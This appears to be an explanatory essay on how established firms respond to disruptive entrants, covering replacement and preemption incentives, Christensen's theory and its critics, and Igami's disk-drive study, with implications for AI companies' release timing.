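# How established firms respond to disruptive rivals, and what this implies for the AI race

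## What can an established firm do when a disruptive rival appears?

When a new technology enters a market, incumbents, the firms already earning profits there, must choose how to respond to entrants, the firms that bring the technology and have no old product there to protect. Economists have studied this choice since the early 1960s, and many management scholars took it up in the 1990s. The incumbent's response affects prices, the pace of research and the work of competition regulators. The companies that build the most capable AI systems now face the same choice, and how quickly they respond also affects how much time they leave for safety work.

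Whether a firm is an incumbent depends on the technology in question. In *The Innovator's Dilemma* (1997), Clayton Christensen classified firms separately for each generation of computer disk drive, so a company that entered with one generation counted as established when the next arrived. By the same reasoning, an AI company can be an incumbent in web search and an entrant in chatbots.

Christensen used "disruptive innovation" more narrowly than most people do, to mean a technology that starts out worse for mainstream customers, improves, and then displaces the established product. His standard example is the 5.25-inch disk drive of 1981. It held 10 megabytes, compared with 60 for the 8-inch drive that minicomputer makers were buying, and each megabyte cost $200 instead of $50. But it weighed 6 pounds instead of 21 and sold for $2,000 instead of $3,000, which suited the new desktop computers.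 Christensen called an innovation "sustaining" if it gives existing customers more of what they already want, however radical the engineering.

### Race, buy or hold back

An incumbent can race to overtake the entrant by putting money and people into the new technology. In *Beware Business Fads*, the economist Joshua Gans recounts that Microsoft ignored web browsers until the mid-1990s, when it realised that Netscape's browser threatened the dominance of its operating system. Bill Gates then announced a new division with thousands of engineers. Microsoft's Internet Explorer became the dominant browser for a time, and Netscape fell out of the market. Gans points out that, in Christensen's own account, entrants need years to bring a poor product up to the mainstream standard, which gives incumbents a chance to overtake them.

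Racing can also be the wrong choice. Kodak became the largest maker of digital cameras in North America, with 28% of the market, and still went bankrupt. Its rival Fujifilm made some digital cameras too, but it mainly applied its skill in film chemistry to other products, such as coatings for flat panel displays. King (2017), in *The Theory of Disruptive Innovation*, argues that Kodak should have asked what winning in digital cameras was worth, because a camera without film brings no repeat sales. Birkinshaw (2023), in *How Incumbent Firms Respond to Emerging Technologies*, notes that while some well-known firms moved too slowly, many others moved too quickly and lost heavily.

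The incumbent can instead buy the entrant or work with it. Disney first cooperated with the computer animation studio Pixar and later bought it, pairing Pixar's films with its own marketing, distribution and theme parks. Gans argues that a merger that weakens competition benefits both firms, as long as the law permits it. Christensen doubted that buying the entrant would often work. He argued that by the time an incumbent sees the need, the entrant may cost too much, and that buying it doesn't resolve the conflict between the old business and the new one.

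The incumbent can also hold back. The video rental chain Blockbuster launched internet video on demand as early as 2000, and Encyclopaedia Britannica led in online encyclopedias as early as 1996. According to Gans, both firms quickly dropped these ventures because they undermined their existing businesses.

A firm may delay a new product to protect old profits, but it may also delay because the product could harm people who neither make nor buy it, and it wants time to reduce the danger. A chemical company, for example, might postpone a profitable new solvent until it knows what the solvent does to groundwater. From outside, this company looks much like Blockbuster, because it has a technology it could sell but does not. Outsiders cannot tell its motive from its public statements, since a firm protecting an old product also has good reason to describe its caution as responsibility.

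A better test is what would end the delay. If the profits on the old solvent disappeared, a company that had been protecting them would launch the new one, while a company worried about groundwater would keep waiting. If tests cleared the new solvent, only the worried company would lose its reason to wait. How the company uses the time is also evidence, because a company delaying for safety should be spending money on safety. Support for a legal limit on the new product is weaker evidence, since the limit would suit both companies.

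Once an entrant is sure to launch, the incumbent's old profits will shrink whatever it does, so protecting them is no longer a reason to wait. The groundwater is still at risk, but one company's restraint now protects less of it.

### Two incentives that pull in opposite directions

Suppose a monopolist earns 10 from its old product and would earn 12 from a new one that replaced it. Without a rival, the new product would add only 2 to its profit. A newcomer that took over the market would gain the full 12, because it has no existing profit to lose. If the new product cost 5 to develop, only the newcomer would develop it.

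This subtraction goes back to Kenneth Arrow's *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962). Arrow considered an invention that lowers the cost of making an existing good, and compared a monopolist's gain from it with that of an inventor who licenses it to a competitive industry. If the monopolist's profit is P before the invention and P′ afterwards, the monopolist gains P′ − P. The inventor collects P′ if the cost saving is large enough that even a monopolist would now charge less than the old competitive price. If the saving is smaller, the old production method limits the royalty, but Arrow showed that the inventor still gains more than the monopolist. The difference grows with the cost saving until it reaches P, the monopolist's entire old profit.

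Economists call this the replacement effect, a term Shapiro (2012), in *Competition and Innovation*, credits to Jean Tirole. They also call it cannibalization, because the new product takes sales from the old one. Arrow's argument depends on the monopolist being secure. He assumed that only the monopolist could invent, and he wrote that a temporary monopoly, open to newcomers with their own inventions, was closer to the competitive case.

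Now suppose a newcomer could also get the new product, in which case the two firms would compete and earn 4 each. The incumbent would earn 12 if it secured the product first and 4, instead of the earlier 10, if it did not, so letting the newcomer in would cost it 8. The newcomer would gain only 4 by getting the product. If a patent on it went to the highest bidder, the incumbent would therefore outbid the newcomer.

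Richard Gilbert and David Newbery made this argument in 1982. Economists call such behaviour preemption, which means moving early so that a rival finds it unprofitable to enter or follow. Salant (1982), in *Comment on Gilbert and Newbery's "Preemptive patenting and the persistence of monopoly"*, summarises the argument as showing that the patent system can lead a monopolist to outspend rivals who are better at research. In the example, the newcomer will spend no more than 4 on development, so an incumbent that needs 7 to get the same result can still come out ahead.

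The argument holds only if a monopoly would earn more than the two rivals combined. Let M be the incumbent's profit if it keeps the market to itself, and let I and E be the profits of the incumbent and the entrant if they compete. The incumbent will bid up to M − I and the entrant up to E, so the incumbent wins when M − I is greater than E, or equivalently when M is greater than I + E. Here M is 12 and I + E is 8, so the incumbent wins. The condition usually holds when the two products are close substitutes, because competition between them lowers prices and shifts part of the profit to customers. It can fail when the entrant would bring in buyers whom the incumbent cannot reach. If M is still 12 but the incumbent would keep 7 after entry and the entrant would earn 6, the incumbent would bid at most 5 and lose.

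An incumbent that wins the new technology does not have to use it. If it bought the patent and left it unused, it would still earn 10 from the old product. That is 6 more than it would earn after entry, so it could outbid a newcomer to whom the patent is worth 4. If launching the new product cost more than the extra 2 it would bring in, the incumbent would do better not to launch it. Protecting its existing profit can therefore lead a firm to race to develop a technology and then keep it off the market.

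### When nobody knows who will succeed, or when

Gilbert and Newbery assumed that the highest bidder gets the invention, but research seldom works that way. In 1983 Jennifer Reinganum modelled a race in which spending raises a firm's chance of success at each moment but never guarantees it. In her model, when the winner takes all or nearly all of the market, the incumbent spends less than the challenger and the challenger is more likely to win, which is the reverse of Gilbert and Newbery's result.

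The reason is that in the race the incumbent keeps earning its old profit until somebody succeeds, while the newcomer earns nothing by waiting. The incumbent's own research shortens the time it can collect that profit. In the auction, the old profit of 10 did not matter because it was about to disappear whoever won.

The example can illustrate this if its figures are read as yearly profits. At an interest rate of 10%, 12 a year for ever is worth 120 today, and 4 a year is worth 40. Let each firm succeed at a rate of 20% a year. Before anyone has succeeded, the value of a firm's position is

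The established firm's expected present value is (current profit + own success rate × value of winning + rival's success rate × value of losing) ÷ (interest rate + both success rates).

Research costs are the same for both firms here, so they don't affect the comparison. If the winner takes the whole market, the incumbent's position is worth (10 + 24 + 0) ÷ 0.5 = 68, and the newcomer's is worth (0 + 24 + 0) ÷ 0.5 = 48. Success would raise the value of either position to 120, a gain of 52 for the incumbent and 72 for the newcomer. The newcomer therefore has the stronger reason to spend on research.

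The outcome changes if a successful newcomer would have to share the market, with each firm earning 4. The same formula then gives the incumbent a gain of 36 and the newcomer a gain of 24, so preemption prevails despite the uncertainty. *Competition and Sequential Research and Development* (2025) attributes to Reinganum the similar point that preemption is strongest when the innovation is "non-drastic", meaning that the old technology still limits what the winner can earn. But if both success rates fall below 5% a year, the newcomer again has the stronger incentive, even with a shared market, because such a distant threat hardly endangers the incumbent's existing profits.

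### Christensen's theory and its critics

Arrow's monopolist delays because it calculates that delay is more profitable. Christensen argued instead that well-run firms fail because they listen to their customers. *How History Shaped the Innovator's Dilemma* (Nicholas, 2021) traces his theory to a 1993 article he published in a business history journal, which drew on Alfred Chandler's work on large, vertically integrated companies. For *The Innovator's Dilemma*, Christensen collected the specifications of every disk drive model introduced between 1975 and 1994.

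Christensen had expected to find that leading firms could not keep up with the pace of change. Instead, he found that established firms led every sustaining innovation in the disk-drive industry, including thin-film recording heads, on which IBM and its rivals each spent more than $100 million. They fell behind on smaller drives, which were simple products built from off-the-shelf parts. Their customers did not want the smaller drives, so managers put their engineers on other work. By the time the drives were good enough for those customers, he argued, the entrants were too far ahead to catch.

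Most newcomers failed too. Of the 17 firms in the industry in 1976, all but IBM's drive business had failed or been taken over by 1995, but 109 of the 129 firms that entered in between also failed.

*How Useful Is the Theory of Disruptive Innovation?* (King and Baatartogtokh, 2015) is the best-known check of the theory outside disk drives. It covers the 77 examples in Christensen's first two books on the subject, the second written with Michael Raynor. King and Baatartogtokh consulted about 80 experts, more than half of them academics, including at least one on the industry in each example. To avoid leading the experts, the interviewers did not mention disruptive innovation until the end. The experts judged whether each case had four features that the theory requires.

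| Element of the theory | Cases that fit, out of 77 |
|---|---|
| Incumbents were steadily improving their product | 53 |
| The improvements went beyond what customers needed | 17 |
| Incumbents could have responded but failed to | 47 |
| Incumbents floundered as a result | 48 |
| All four | 7 |

Only 9% of the cases fit the whole theory, although the theory's own proponents had chosen them. In 30 cases the experts doubted that the incumbent could have responded at all. For instance, post offices had little control over their labour practices or prices, and could hardly have built an email service to rival AOL. So some firms do nothing because they can't respond, which an outsider can easily mistake for a choice. The interviews also suggested other causes of decline. Steelmakers had pension and health care commitments that they could not drop. In at least 40% of the cases, changing conditions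 had made large scale more profitable and left room for fewer firms of any kind. In at least 30%, so many newcomers entered that some were bound to find a better business model than the few incumbents did.

Christensen's forecasts also had mixed success. He and Joseph Bower warned that makers of 2.5-inch drives were putting themselves at risk by ignoring the 1.8-inch drive, but the 1.8-inch drive later went out of production and the 2.5-inch drive survived.

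Gans thought the test too literal. In *Disrupting the Theory of Disruption* (2015), a post on the blog Digitopoly, he argued that the first element only identifies the firms to which the theory applies, so the 24 cases without it should be dropped. He called the second element a sideshow, since a firm can serve its customers perfectly and still fall to a disruptive rival. He would have asked how many of the remaining 53 incumbents suffered a blow from which they never recovered. On the looser standard of floundering, which 48 of the 77 incumbents met, at least 24 of the 53 must qualify (53 + 48 − 77 = 24). That is a much better result for the theory than 7 out of 77, though Gans's stricter standard would lower the count.

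Baatartogtokh replied that the second element could not be dropped, because Christensen and Raynor had used it to explain why incumbents leave part of the market open to newcomers. In the journal's 2016 follow-up debate, Vázquez Sampere and Bienenstock rejected King and Baatartogtokh's conclusions, while Zuckerman asked whether both supporters and critics had stressed the wrong parts of the theory. Christensen, McDonald and colleagues (2018) maintained in *Disruptive Innovation* that many people still misunderstood the theory's core concepts.

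Even on Gans's terms, the case counts cannot be used to forecast, because Christensen and Raynor picked examples in which a newcomer had done something striking. Neither 7 in 77 nor 24 in 53 measures how often a new technology displaces the leading firm. King and Baatartogtokh would keep the theory as a warning to complacent managers but would not use it to predict what a typical incumbent will do. Gans reports that incumbents in the disk drive industry were usually late to a new drive size, then caught up by outspending the entrants or buying them.

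### Why theory alone cannot settle the question

In the worked example, small changes in the assumptions reversed the answer. The incumbent lagged when it faced no rival and led when a newcomer threatened to share its market. It lagged again when the winner would take everything and the date of the win was uncertain. To know which case applies to an industry, one needs to measure how far the new product displaces the old, how sharply profits fall when another firm enters, how much innovation costs each firm, and how close the rival is.

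The effect of competition on a firm's incentive to innovate also depends on the law. *Looking for Mr. Schumpeter* (Gilbert, 2006), a survey, finds that competition generally strengthens this incentive where innovators get exclusive rights and weakens it where the rights are nonexclusive, with important exceptions in both cases. The empirical studies it reviews give this pattern some support.

Observing who moved first does not reveal firms' incentives, because all the incentives operate at once. An incumbent that adopts a technology two years after its rivals may have had a weak motive to preempt them, or it may have had a strong motive but an even stronger wish to protect its old sales. The number of competitors is also a poor guide, because it is partly a result of earlier innovation.

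*Estimating the Innovator's Dilemma* (Igami, 2013) addresses these difficulties with a structural study, which fits an economic model of firms' decisions to data and then simulates what would happen if one incentive were missing. Mitsuru Igami first used disk drive prices and sales to estimate how readily buyers switched between old and new products, and from this calculated what each firm would earn with any given number of competitors. He then searched for the innovation costs that best explained when firms actually entered, innovated or left. Finally, he reran the industry's history in the model with firms that ignored either cannibalization or preemption, and compared when they adopted the new drive.

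The method suits delay that protects profits, because the model is based on profits. But if a firm held back a profitable product to protect outsiders from a risk, a model of this kind would wrongly attribute the delay to another cause, most likely a high cost of innovation for that firm.

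## Why do established firms often adopt new technology late?

Between 1977 and 1999, hard disk drive makers went through five disk sizes, from 14 inches down to 2.5. Only about half of the incumbents moved to a new size, and those that did were about two years behind the entrants. Igami found this pattern in 1,378 records, each covering one firm in one year, which he compiled from the yearly trade publication DISK/TREND.

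Part of the pattern could come from how the publication listed newcomers. It included them only once they had announced a product, so a newcomer that had hesitated for years would look quick. To check this, Igami counted every newcomer as waiting from the year the industry agreed on the new size, even if the company did not exist yet, which makes newcomers look slower than they were. Incumbents were still only half as likely as newcomers to adopt in any given year, after he controlled for each firm's home region, type of business and the number of firms already active.

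The replacement effect could lead established firms to adopt new technology late, while the threat of entry should push them to adopt it sooner. Changing may also be cheaper or more expensive for an incumbent than for a newcomer. Igami measured these influences in the move from 5.25-inch to 3.5-inch hard drives between 1981 and 1998, which 259 of his records cover. He chose this move because both sizes were used in desktop computers. The 14-inch, 8-inch and 2.5-inch drives were used in mainframes, minicomputers and notebooks, so changes in the markets for those machines would have complicated the comparison.

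Eleven incumbents were in the market at the start, and 14 potential entrants appeared later. In 1983, the Scottish firm Rodime became the first to make 3.5-inch drives in volume. Firms broadly agreed on which size was coming next, but they still had to find a working arrangement of components, build new assembly lines and get them to run reliably.

### How Igami estimated the incentives

Igami first estimated how readily buyers switched between drive sizes. Raw prices and sales are misleading, because a drive that people like for other reasons can sell well at a high price, which makes buyers look indifferent to price. He therefore used price differences that probably came from production costs, such as those also seen in other regions. With this correction, the estimated sensitivity to price more than tripled. At the same price and capacity, buyers preferred the smaller drive.

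He then worked out what the drives cost to make, assuming that each firm chose its most profitable output given what its rivals produced. A firm selling both sizes has to consider that each additional small drive also lowers the price of its large ones. Given the demand estimates, only one production cost makes the observed output the most profitable choice, so he used that cost.

From demand and costs, he could calculate each firm's yearly profit under any line-up of firms, such as five making only old drives, three making both and six making only new ones. Comparing line-ups then showed him how much a firm that already sells old drives gains by adding new ones, and how much it loses when another rival arrives.

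The remaining unknown was the one-off cost of adopting the new drive. No trade report lists this cost, so Igami estimated it from firms' choices. Each year in the model, an incumbent can leave the industry, keep making only the old drive or pay to add the new one, and a newcomer can enter or give up. The value of adopting depends on later profits, which depend on what rivals do next, so he solved the model backwards from 1998, when the old drives had almost disappeared. He then searched for the adoption costs that made the firms' actual choices most likely.

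A simplified version shows the logic. Suppose that adopting raises the value of a firm by G and costs C, both in billions of dollars, and that nobody leaves the industry. Firms also have private reasons to adopt or wait in a particular year, which the model treats as random. The expected share of incumbents that adopt in a year is then

Share adopting = e^(G − C) ÷ (1 + e^(G − C))

where e is about 2.72. If G is 3 and half of the incumbents adopt, C must be 3. If only 27% adopt, C must be 4.

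In the 2013 draft, the estimated cost was $1.99 billion for an incumbent and $4.60 billion for an entrant. According to *Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization* (2021), a survey of such models, the published estimates run from $0.6 billion to $1.6 billion, and incumbents again pay less. Those sums are comparable to the annual research spending of a specialised drive maker such as Seagate.

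The draft's model reproduces the industry's history fairly well. In the trade reports, the number of incumbents making both sizes peaked at seven and the number of entrants at ten, while the model's peaks are about five and ten. By 1998, four of those incumbents and three entrants were left, compared with about five of each in the model. So the incumbents that adopted survived at a higher rate than the entrants that had adopted before them.

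### Removing one incentive at a time

To measure the gap in timing, Igami took the cumulative share of each group that had adopted by a given year, and averaged the difference over the first half of the period. A gap of 10 points means, for example, that 30% of incumbents had adopted when 40% of entrants had. The draft gives these results for the full model and for simulations with one influence missing:

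| Simulation (2013 draft) | Average gap, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Estimated model, nothing removed | 10.32 |
| No cannibalization | 5.27 |
| No preemption | 16.45 |
| No cost advantage for incumbents | 51.73 |

To remove cannibalization, Igami split each incumbent in his model into two independent firms. One kept the old drive, and the other decided whether to launch the new one without considering its effect on old sales. The number of offshoots making the new drives during the 1990s was then about the same as the number of entrants. He had also considered treating the two sizes as separate markets, but the results depended heavily on where he set the boundary between them.

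According to the draft, cannibalization explains at least 51% of the gap. But a fall from 10.32 to 5.27 is a 49% reduction, and 51% is the share that remained. The discrepancy matters little now because the figure in Igami's published 2017 article is at least 57%.

Some of the gap remains even without cannibalization, which is surprising if incumbents also had lower costs and a motive to preempt. A likely reason is that incumbents in Igami's model can wait, while a newcomer must enter at once or disappear. Igami assumed this because no newcomer in his data waited more than a year. Even an incumbent with no old sales to protect could therefore wait for a bigger market and a lower adoption cost, which he assumed fell by about 6% a year.

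In the simulation without preemption, firms assume they cannot influence the number of rivals, so they have no reason to adopt first, and the gap grows by 59%. The published version instead measures how many incumbents eventually move to the new size. *Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization* reports that this number is 38% lower when incumbents assume that newcomers will not react to them. The survey adds that such tests are hard to set up because they require firms to act on beliefs that are wrong within the simulated industry.

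The 51.73 figure comes from making both groups pay $3.30 billion to adopt, in which case at most two incumbents make the new drive. This figure deserves less weight than the others because the incumbents' cost advantage behind it is fragile. In the draft's estimates, an entrant that later leaves recovers $4.00 billion of the $4.60 billion it spent, so it permanently loses only $0.60 billion, compared with $1.99 billion for an incumbent. Igami also acknowledges that entrants may have been better at innovating.

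The cost advantage also depends on how heavily firms discount the future. Igami assumed they value a dollar of next year's profit at 88 cents today. If they value it at 82 cents, the advantage shifts to entrants, who pay $1.42 billion while incumbents pay $1.72 billion. The lower value matched firms' year-by-year choices more closely, but he rejected it partly because it led to too few adopters overall. He could not calculate meaningful standard errors for any of these costs.

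The percentages cannot be summed to explain the whole delay, because each simulation removes only one influence. Cannibalization delayed adoption by incumbents, and the prospect of competition only partly offset this effect.

### The preemption window

That push was strong for only a few years. In the 2013 draft, an incumbent's estimated chance of adopting in a given year starts low, because the market for drives was still small. It climbs to 37% in 1988, just before demand took off, then drops to about 1% and recovers only slightly by 1997.

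Igami attributes both the peak and the drop to preemption. Before 1988, incumbents saw sales growing and wanted to enter the new market before rivals filled it. Afterwards, about a dozen firms were already making the new drives, and the profit left for another would not cover the cost of entry. An incumbent that had not entered by then was therefore better off staying out. This would help explain why so many incumbents never entered, which a two-year lag alone cannot explain.

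The model's probabilities of 37% and 1% depend on its assumption that incumbents are identical apart from each year's luck. If some of the eleven were always bad at making small drives, the capable ones would have moved by 1988 and the rest would hardly ever move, even if no firm thought about preemption. With so few firms, it is hard to tell this explanation from preemption. The model also assumes that every firm foresees demand perfectly. Real managers in 1987 had to guess when sales would take off, and some may have waited too long because they did not know how little time they had.

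Estimates of preemption can also depend on who moves first within each year. In the draft, all firms decide simultaneously. Igami had tried a fixed order and disliked it, partly because it gives the first group an advantage. The published version nevertheless uses a fixed order, in which incumbents that make only old drives move first and potential entrants move last. *Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization* reports that the cost estimates changed little under other orders. Igami and Uetake (2016) had firms take turns at random when they modelled the industry's later mergers in *Mergers, Innovation, and Entry-Exit Dynamics*.

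### Could inertia explain the delay instead?

A firm may also adopt late because it is bad at change. Henderson and Clark (1990), in *Architectural Innovation*, distinguish between knowing how to make a product's parts and knowing how the parts fit together. Their example is a maker of large ceiling fans. Central air conditioning would require new technologies, so the firm would almost certainly see that it had a lot to learn. A portable fan uses much the same blade, motor and controls, but in a different arrangement, so the firm may underestimate how much it has to relearn.

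They argue that established firms struggle with this kind of innovation because of how those firms store knowledge. Once an industry settles on a design, engineers stop asking how the parts should fit together and concentrate on improving each part. The old arrangement comes to determine who talks to whom and which information people treat as important. Some of the firm's knowledge then hinders it, and nobody can easily tell which part.

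Xerox had invented the core technologies of plain-paper copying, but when competitors brought out small copiers in the mid-1970s, Xerox took almost eight years to produce a competitive one and lost half of its market share in that time. RCA's engineers built a portable transistor radio in the 1950s, but the company saw little reason to pursue it. Sony entered the American market with such radios, using technology licensed from RCA, and RCA struggled to match them even after their success was obvious.

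The 3.5-inch drive looks like a similar case, since firms had to find a new arrangement of components by trial and error. But Igami estimated that incumbents had lower adoption costs than entrants, whereas one would expect higher costs if inertia had been the main obstacle. In the 2011 version of his study, he suggested that much of what researchers had called inertia might be cannibalization.

That is a somewhat stronger claim than the estimates support. The adoption cost is a net figure, combining any handicap from old habits with any advantage from existing customers, research and experience. An incumbent could suffer badly from inertia and still adopt at a lower cost than a newcomer that had to build a company from nothing. Igami makes this point in the 2013 draft. His simulations show that incumbents had enough reason to adopt late even without inertia, but they don't establish how much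 inertia there was.

Incentives and ability can also be hard to separate. Henderson (1993), in *Underinvestment and Incompetence as Responses to Radical Innovation*, studied the makers of photolithographic aligners, machines used in producing computer chips. She warns that testing economic incentives alone will give spurious or noisy results if organisational effects are significant. Wu, Wan and Levinthal (2014) quote her finding that incumbents seem to have "rationally anticipated less productive research efforts" and so invested no more than entrants. On this account, a firm that knows it is bad at something sensibly spends little on it, and someone who saw only the spending could mistake the lack of ability for a lack of incentive.

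Igami's model is less prone to this error than a simple comparison of budgets, because he estimated cannibalization from buyers' behaviour and gave incumbents a separate development cost. But that cost includes everything the profit calculations leave out. The managers Christensen described neglected small drives because their existing customers did not want them. In the model, they would look the same as managers who had examined the small drive carefully and found it too expensive to develop.

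Kaplan and Henderson, in *Organizational Rigidity, Incentives and Technological Change*, describe the common advice that an established firm should give a radical technology to an isolated unit with its own processes and often its own pay schemes. This could help the firm and its owners if old habits are the problem. If the problem is cannibalization, the unit will adopt sooner only if its managers can ignore the damage to the old product, and the owners will still bear that damage. Igami's split incumbents resemble such units but are fully independent. They adopt earlier because nobody in charge of them loses money when sales of the old product fall.

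Individual cases rarely settle which explanation is right. Gans attributed the end of Blockbuster's and Britannica's early internet ventures to the harm they did to the existing business. *Internal Disagreement and Disruptive Technologies* gives different reasons. Too few households had broadband when Blockbuster launched its service, and Britannica's online encyclopedia ran into conflict with the company's salesforce. The salesforce conflict could support either explanation, since the salespeople were protecting old income and were also part of an organisation built around printed books. The broadband problem supports neither, because Blockbuster was too early. Konno (2026) examined 149 documents on disruptive innovation and still had to sort out the competing definitions and mechanisms.

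### Did the delay do any harm?

The simulations in Igami's 2013 draft suggest that when incumbent disk drive makers waited in order to protect their profits, this did not make everyone else worse off. He added the gains to buyers, the profits of firms and the money that firms recovered when they left the industry, then subtracted the cost of adoption. For 1981 to 1998, the total was $117.6 billion, discounted to 1981.

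Igami then simulated a subsidy that covered incumbents' entire adoption cost. The number of incumbents making both sizes peaked at eight in 1987, instead of five in 1989, but the total fell by 4.8%. Buyers gained nothing overall because the market was small in the early years, more firms later dropped out, and the more active incumbents discouraged newcomers. Helping newcomers also lowered the total. Five of the potential entrants were Californian firms founded by former employees of existing drive makers, and a strict ban on non-compete clauses might have let them start earlier. When Igami had them start two years earlier, the total fell by 8%.

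Rodime obtained a patent in 1986 on the concept of a 3.5-inch drive and fought over it in court for years. Igami simulated two patent scenarios. In the first, the authorities announced before 1981 that only the first firms to adopt could make the new drive. Seven of the eleven incumbents adopted immediately, and nobody else could follow. Buyers lost $18.1 billion, but firms spent $25.6 billion less on adoption, and the total for buyers and firms rose by 0.5%. In the second, a court surprised the industry in 1988 by giving Rodime a monopoly. Most firms had already paid to adopt by then, so there was little left to save, and the total fell by 48%. In the actual case, appeals courts ruled against Rodime in 1995 and 1996. Being first had not protected the company, which had announced in 1991 that it would file for bankruptcy and had stopped making drives long before the rulings.

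Competition still mattered in these simulations. When Igami simulated a halt to trade in drives between the United States and the rest of the world, the total fell by 15%, and only American manufacturers gained. But once four or five firms were making the same drive, another firm brought buyers little extra benefit and still had to pay the full cost of adoption.

Igami also calculated what a planner would do to make the total as large as possible. The planner would have a single incumbent adopt the new drive in 1986, the same year a monopolist without rivals would choose. Rodime was shipping in volume three years earlier, so by this standard some of the entrants adopted too early. This conclusion assumes that costs fall over time regardless of what firms do. If manufacturers learned to make drives more cheaply by making them, the early adopters helped lower later prices, and waiting until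 1986 would have been less attractive.

### How far the disk drive result applies

Igami's figure of at least 57% comes from one transition in one industry, and he chose a transition in which the old and new products competed directly. Where a new product first sells to different customers, as in Christensen's account of earlier drive sizes, it takes fewer sales from the old one, so cannibalization should explain less of any delay. Part of the cannibalization Igami measured also follows from his demand model, which assumes that a new drive draws buyers from the alternatives in proportion to their market shares.

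The firms also had a shared technical roadmap. Igami took the idea of the 3.5-inch drive as given and studied who brought it to market and when. In an industry where nobody knows which technology will work, an incumbent can be late because it backed the wrong one, or because it has not yet made the necessary discovery. His simulations include neither possibility. They are also of little use for understanding an industry with only two or three serious competitors, where one firm's move can change everyone's prospects.

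A 3.5-inch drive was no more dangerous to outsiders than a 5.25-inch one, so no drive maker had a safety reason to wait. This makes the industry a good place to measure delay that protects profit. It also means that Igami's totals do not include harm to third parties, so the finding that delay did society little harm cannot be applied to a hazardous product, for which waiting might be worth far more. When a firm could be delaying to protect profit, safety or both, as with Google's delay in releasing a chatbot, lateness alone is poor evidence of caution.

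## Does a close rival make the leader innovate faster?

The disk drive makers that Igami (2017) studied each faced one large decision about whether and when to adopt the next drive size. Many technology firms improve the same product year after year, and they usually know roughly how far ahead or behind they are. That gap may affect how hard they work. Reinganum's model leaves out this effect because past research brings a firm no closer to success, so no firm is ever ahead.

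In *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (1983), Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues studied races in which one firm is ahead, and asked when such a race stays competitive and when the trailing firm gives up. Suppose the prize is too small to cover both firms' research costs if both keep going to the end. If the follower can never overtake the leader's research, the leader will be the first to reach the point where continuing is profitable whatever the rival does. Both firms can foresee this, so the follower quits at the start, even if the lead is tiny and the follower would have had almost as good a chance of making the discovery.

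### A race between two firms

In a numerical example of one of their models, two firms race for a prize worth 20. In each period a firm can stand still at no cost, walk one step towards the invention at a cost of 1, or sprint two steps at a cost of 3. Neither firm sees the other's move until the period is over. If both reach the finish in the same period, the one that has gone further wins, and a coin toss decides an exact tie.

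When two level firms have six steps to go, rivalry doubles their speed and uses up nearly all of the profit. A firm with no rival would walk, finishing after six periods with a profit of 14. The two rivals both sprint and finish in three periods. Each spends 9 for an even chance of winning 20, so each expects to earn 1.

The race looks different once one firm is ahead. With the leader one step from the finish, the two firms behave as follows:

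| Follower's gap | Leader | Follower |
|---|---|---|
| None | Sprints | Sprints |
| One step | Sprints with 70% probability, otherwise walks | Quits with 80% probability, otherwise sprints |
| Two steps or more | Walks | Quits |

A follower two steps behind gains nothing by innovating fast, because it would still be behind even if the leader innovated slowly. It therefore quits, and the leader can slow down. A follower one step behind could catch up with a slow leader, so the leader has to innovate fast often enough to make trying to catch up unprofitable.

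A bigger prize makes level firms start sprinting earlier. If it were 40 instead of 20, they would sprint whenever they were within 12 steps of the finish, instead of six. But a follower two steps behind would still quit.

A follower that is one step behind has a chance only because the leader learns too late that it has sped up. If the firms could observe each other twice as often, the follower would give up at half the gap, and with continuous observation it would give up at any gap. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) includes a similar delay in a model of AI companies, whose internal systems can be well ahead of anything their rivals have seen. The follower can also get ahead by luck. If research has two stages, a firm that started later may still finish the first stage sooner, and the former leader may then quit.

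In *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race*, Harris and Vickers (1985) found that the winner often behaves exactly as if it had no rival. They suggested that potential competition may therefore matter little to an incumbent monopolist in a patent race. *Racing with Uncertainty* (Harris and Vickers, 1987) added technological uncertainty. In its main model, the leader tries harder than the follower, and efforts rise as the gap between them narrows.

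*Dynamic R&D Competition* (Grossman and Shapiro, 1985) reaches a similar result and explains why. In its model, a firm's effort depends on how much a breakthrough would add to the firm's value. Suppose the prize is worth 100 and the leader, one breakthrough away from it, has a position worth 60. Success would add 40. If the follower draws level, the leader's position might be worth only 35, because the rival could now win at any moment, so success would add 65. The follower also has more to gain. If its trailing position was worth 10, drawing level added 25, but winning would now add 65. Both firms therefore speed up.

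The effect of first pulling ahead on a firm's spending is less certain. The firm is closer to the prize, which encourages it to spend more, but it may also face a weaker rival, which lets it relax. In most of Grossman and Shapiro's simulations where the follower stayed in the race, the leader sped up. The follower never did, and it was most likely to quit when the prize was small or simply staying active was expensive.

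These races end when somebody wins. In most industries the loser still has something to sell, and the rivals also compete on price.

### Intel with and without AMD

*Does AMD Spur Intel to Innovate More?* (Goettler and Gordon, 2011) studies personal computer processors from 1993 to 2004, when Intel and its smaller rival AMD made 95% of those sold. Benchmark tests measure progress in this industry directly, whereas most studies of innovation have to use indirect measures such as patents. Processor performance doubled about every seven quarters.

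Goettler and Gordon built a structural model, as Igami did, but theirs includes customers who plan ahead. Each quarter, customers compare the processor they own with those on sale and decide whether to upgrade now or wait for something better or cheaper. The firms set prices and research budgets with this in mind. Research can fail in any quarter, but it succeeds more often when a firm spends more. It also succeeds more often when a firm is behind, because the two companies licensed technology to each other and the laggard could learn from the leader.

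Goettler and Gordon estimated the customer preferences and research efficiencies that best reproduced average prices, market shares and rates of improvement. They then simulated the industry twice, once without AMD and once with Intel facing an exact copy of itself. They compared the results with what a planner would choose to maximise the combined benefit to customers and firms. In the model, processor quality improves in steps of about 20%.

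| Simulated market | Quarters in which the best processor improves |
|---|---|
| Intel and AMD | 60% |
| Intel alone | 62% |
| Intel and an identical rival | 50% |
| Planner | 87% |

Before rounding, innovation is 4.2% faster in the simulation where Intel is alone. But Intel would then spend about $1.7 billion a quarter on research, twice what the two firms together spend in the simulation with AMD.

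Intel would keep innovating without AMD because processors do not wear out. In 2004, 82% of computer purchases were replacements, and people who already own a working processor will pay for another only if it is clearly better, so Intel would still be competing with the processors it had already sold. Without AMD, it could also charge more for each upgrade, which would make improvements more profitable.

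Customers would still be worse off without AMD, by about $12 billion a year, because prices would be 50% higher and the slightly faster progress would not make up for this. Intel's additional profit would be larger than their loss, so customers and firms together would be about 1% better off.

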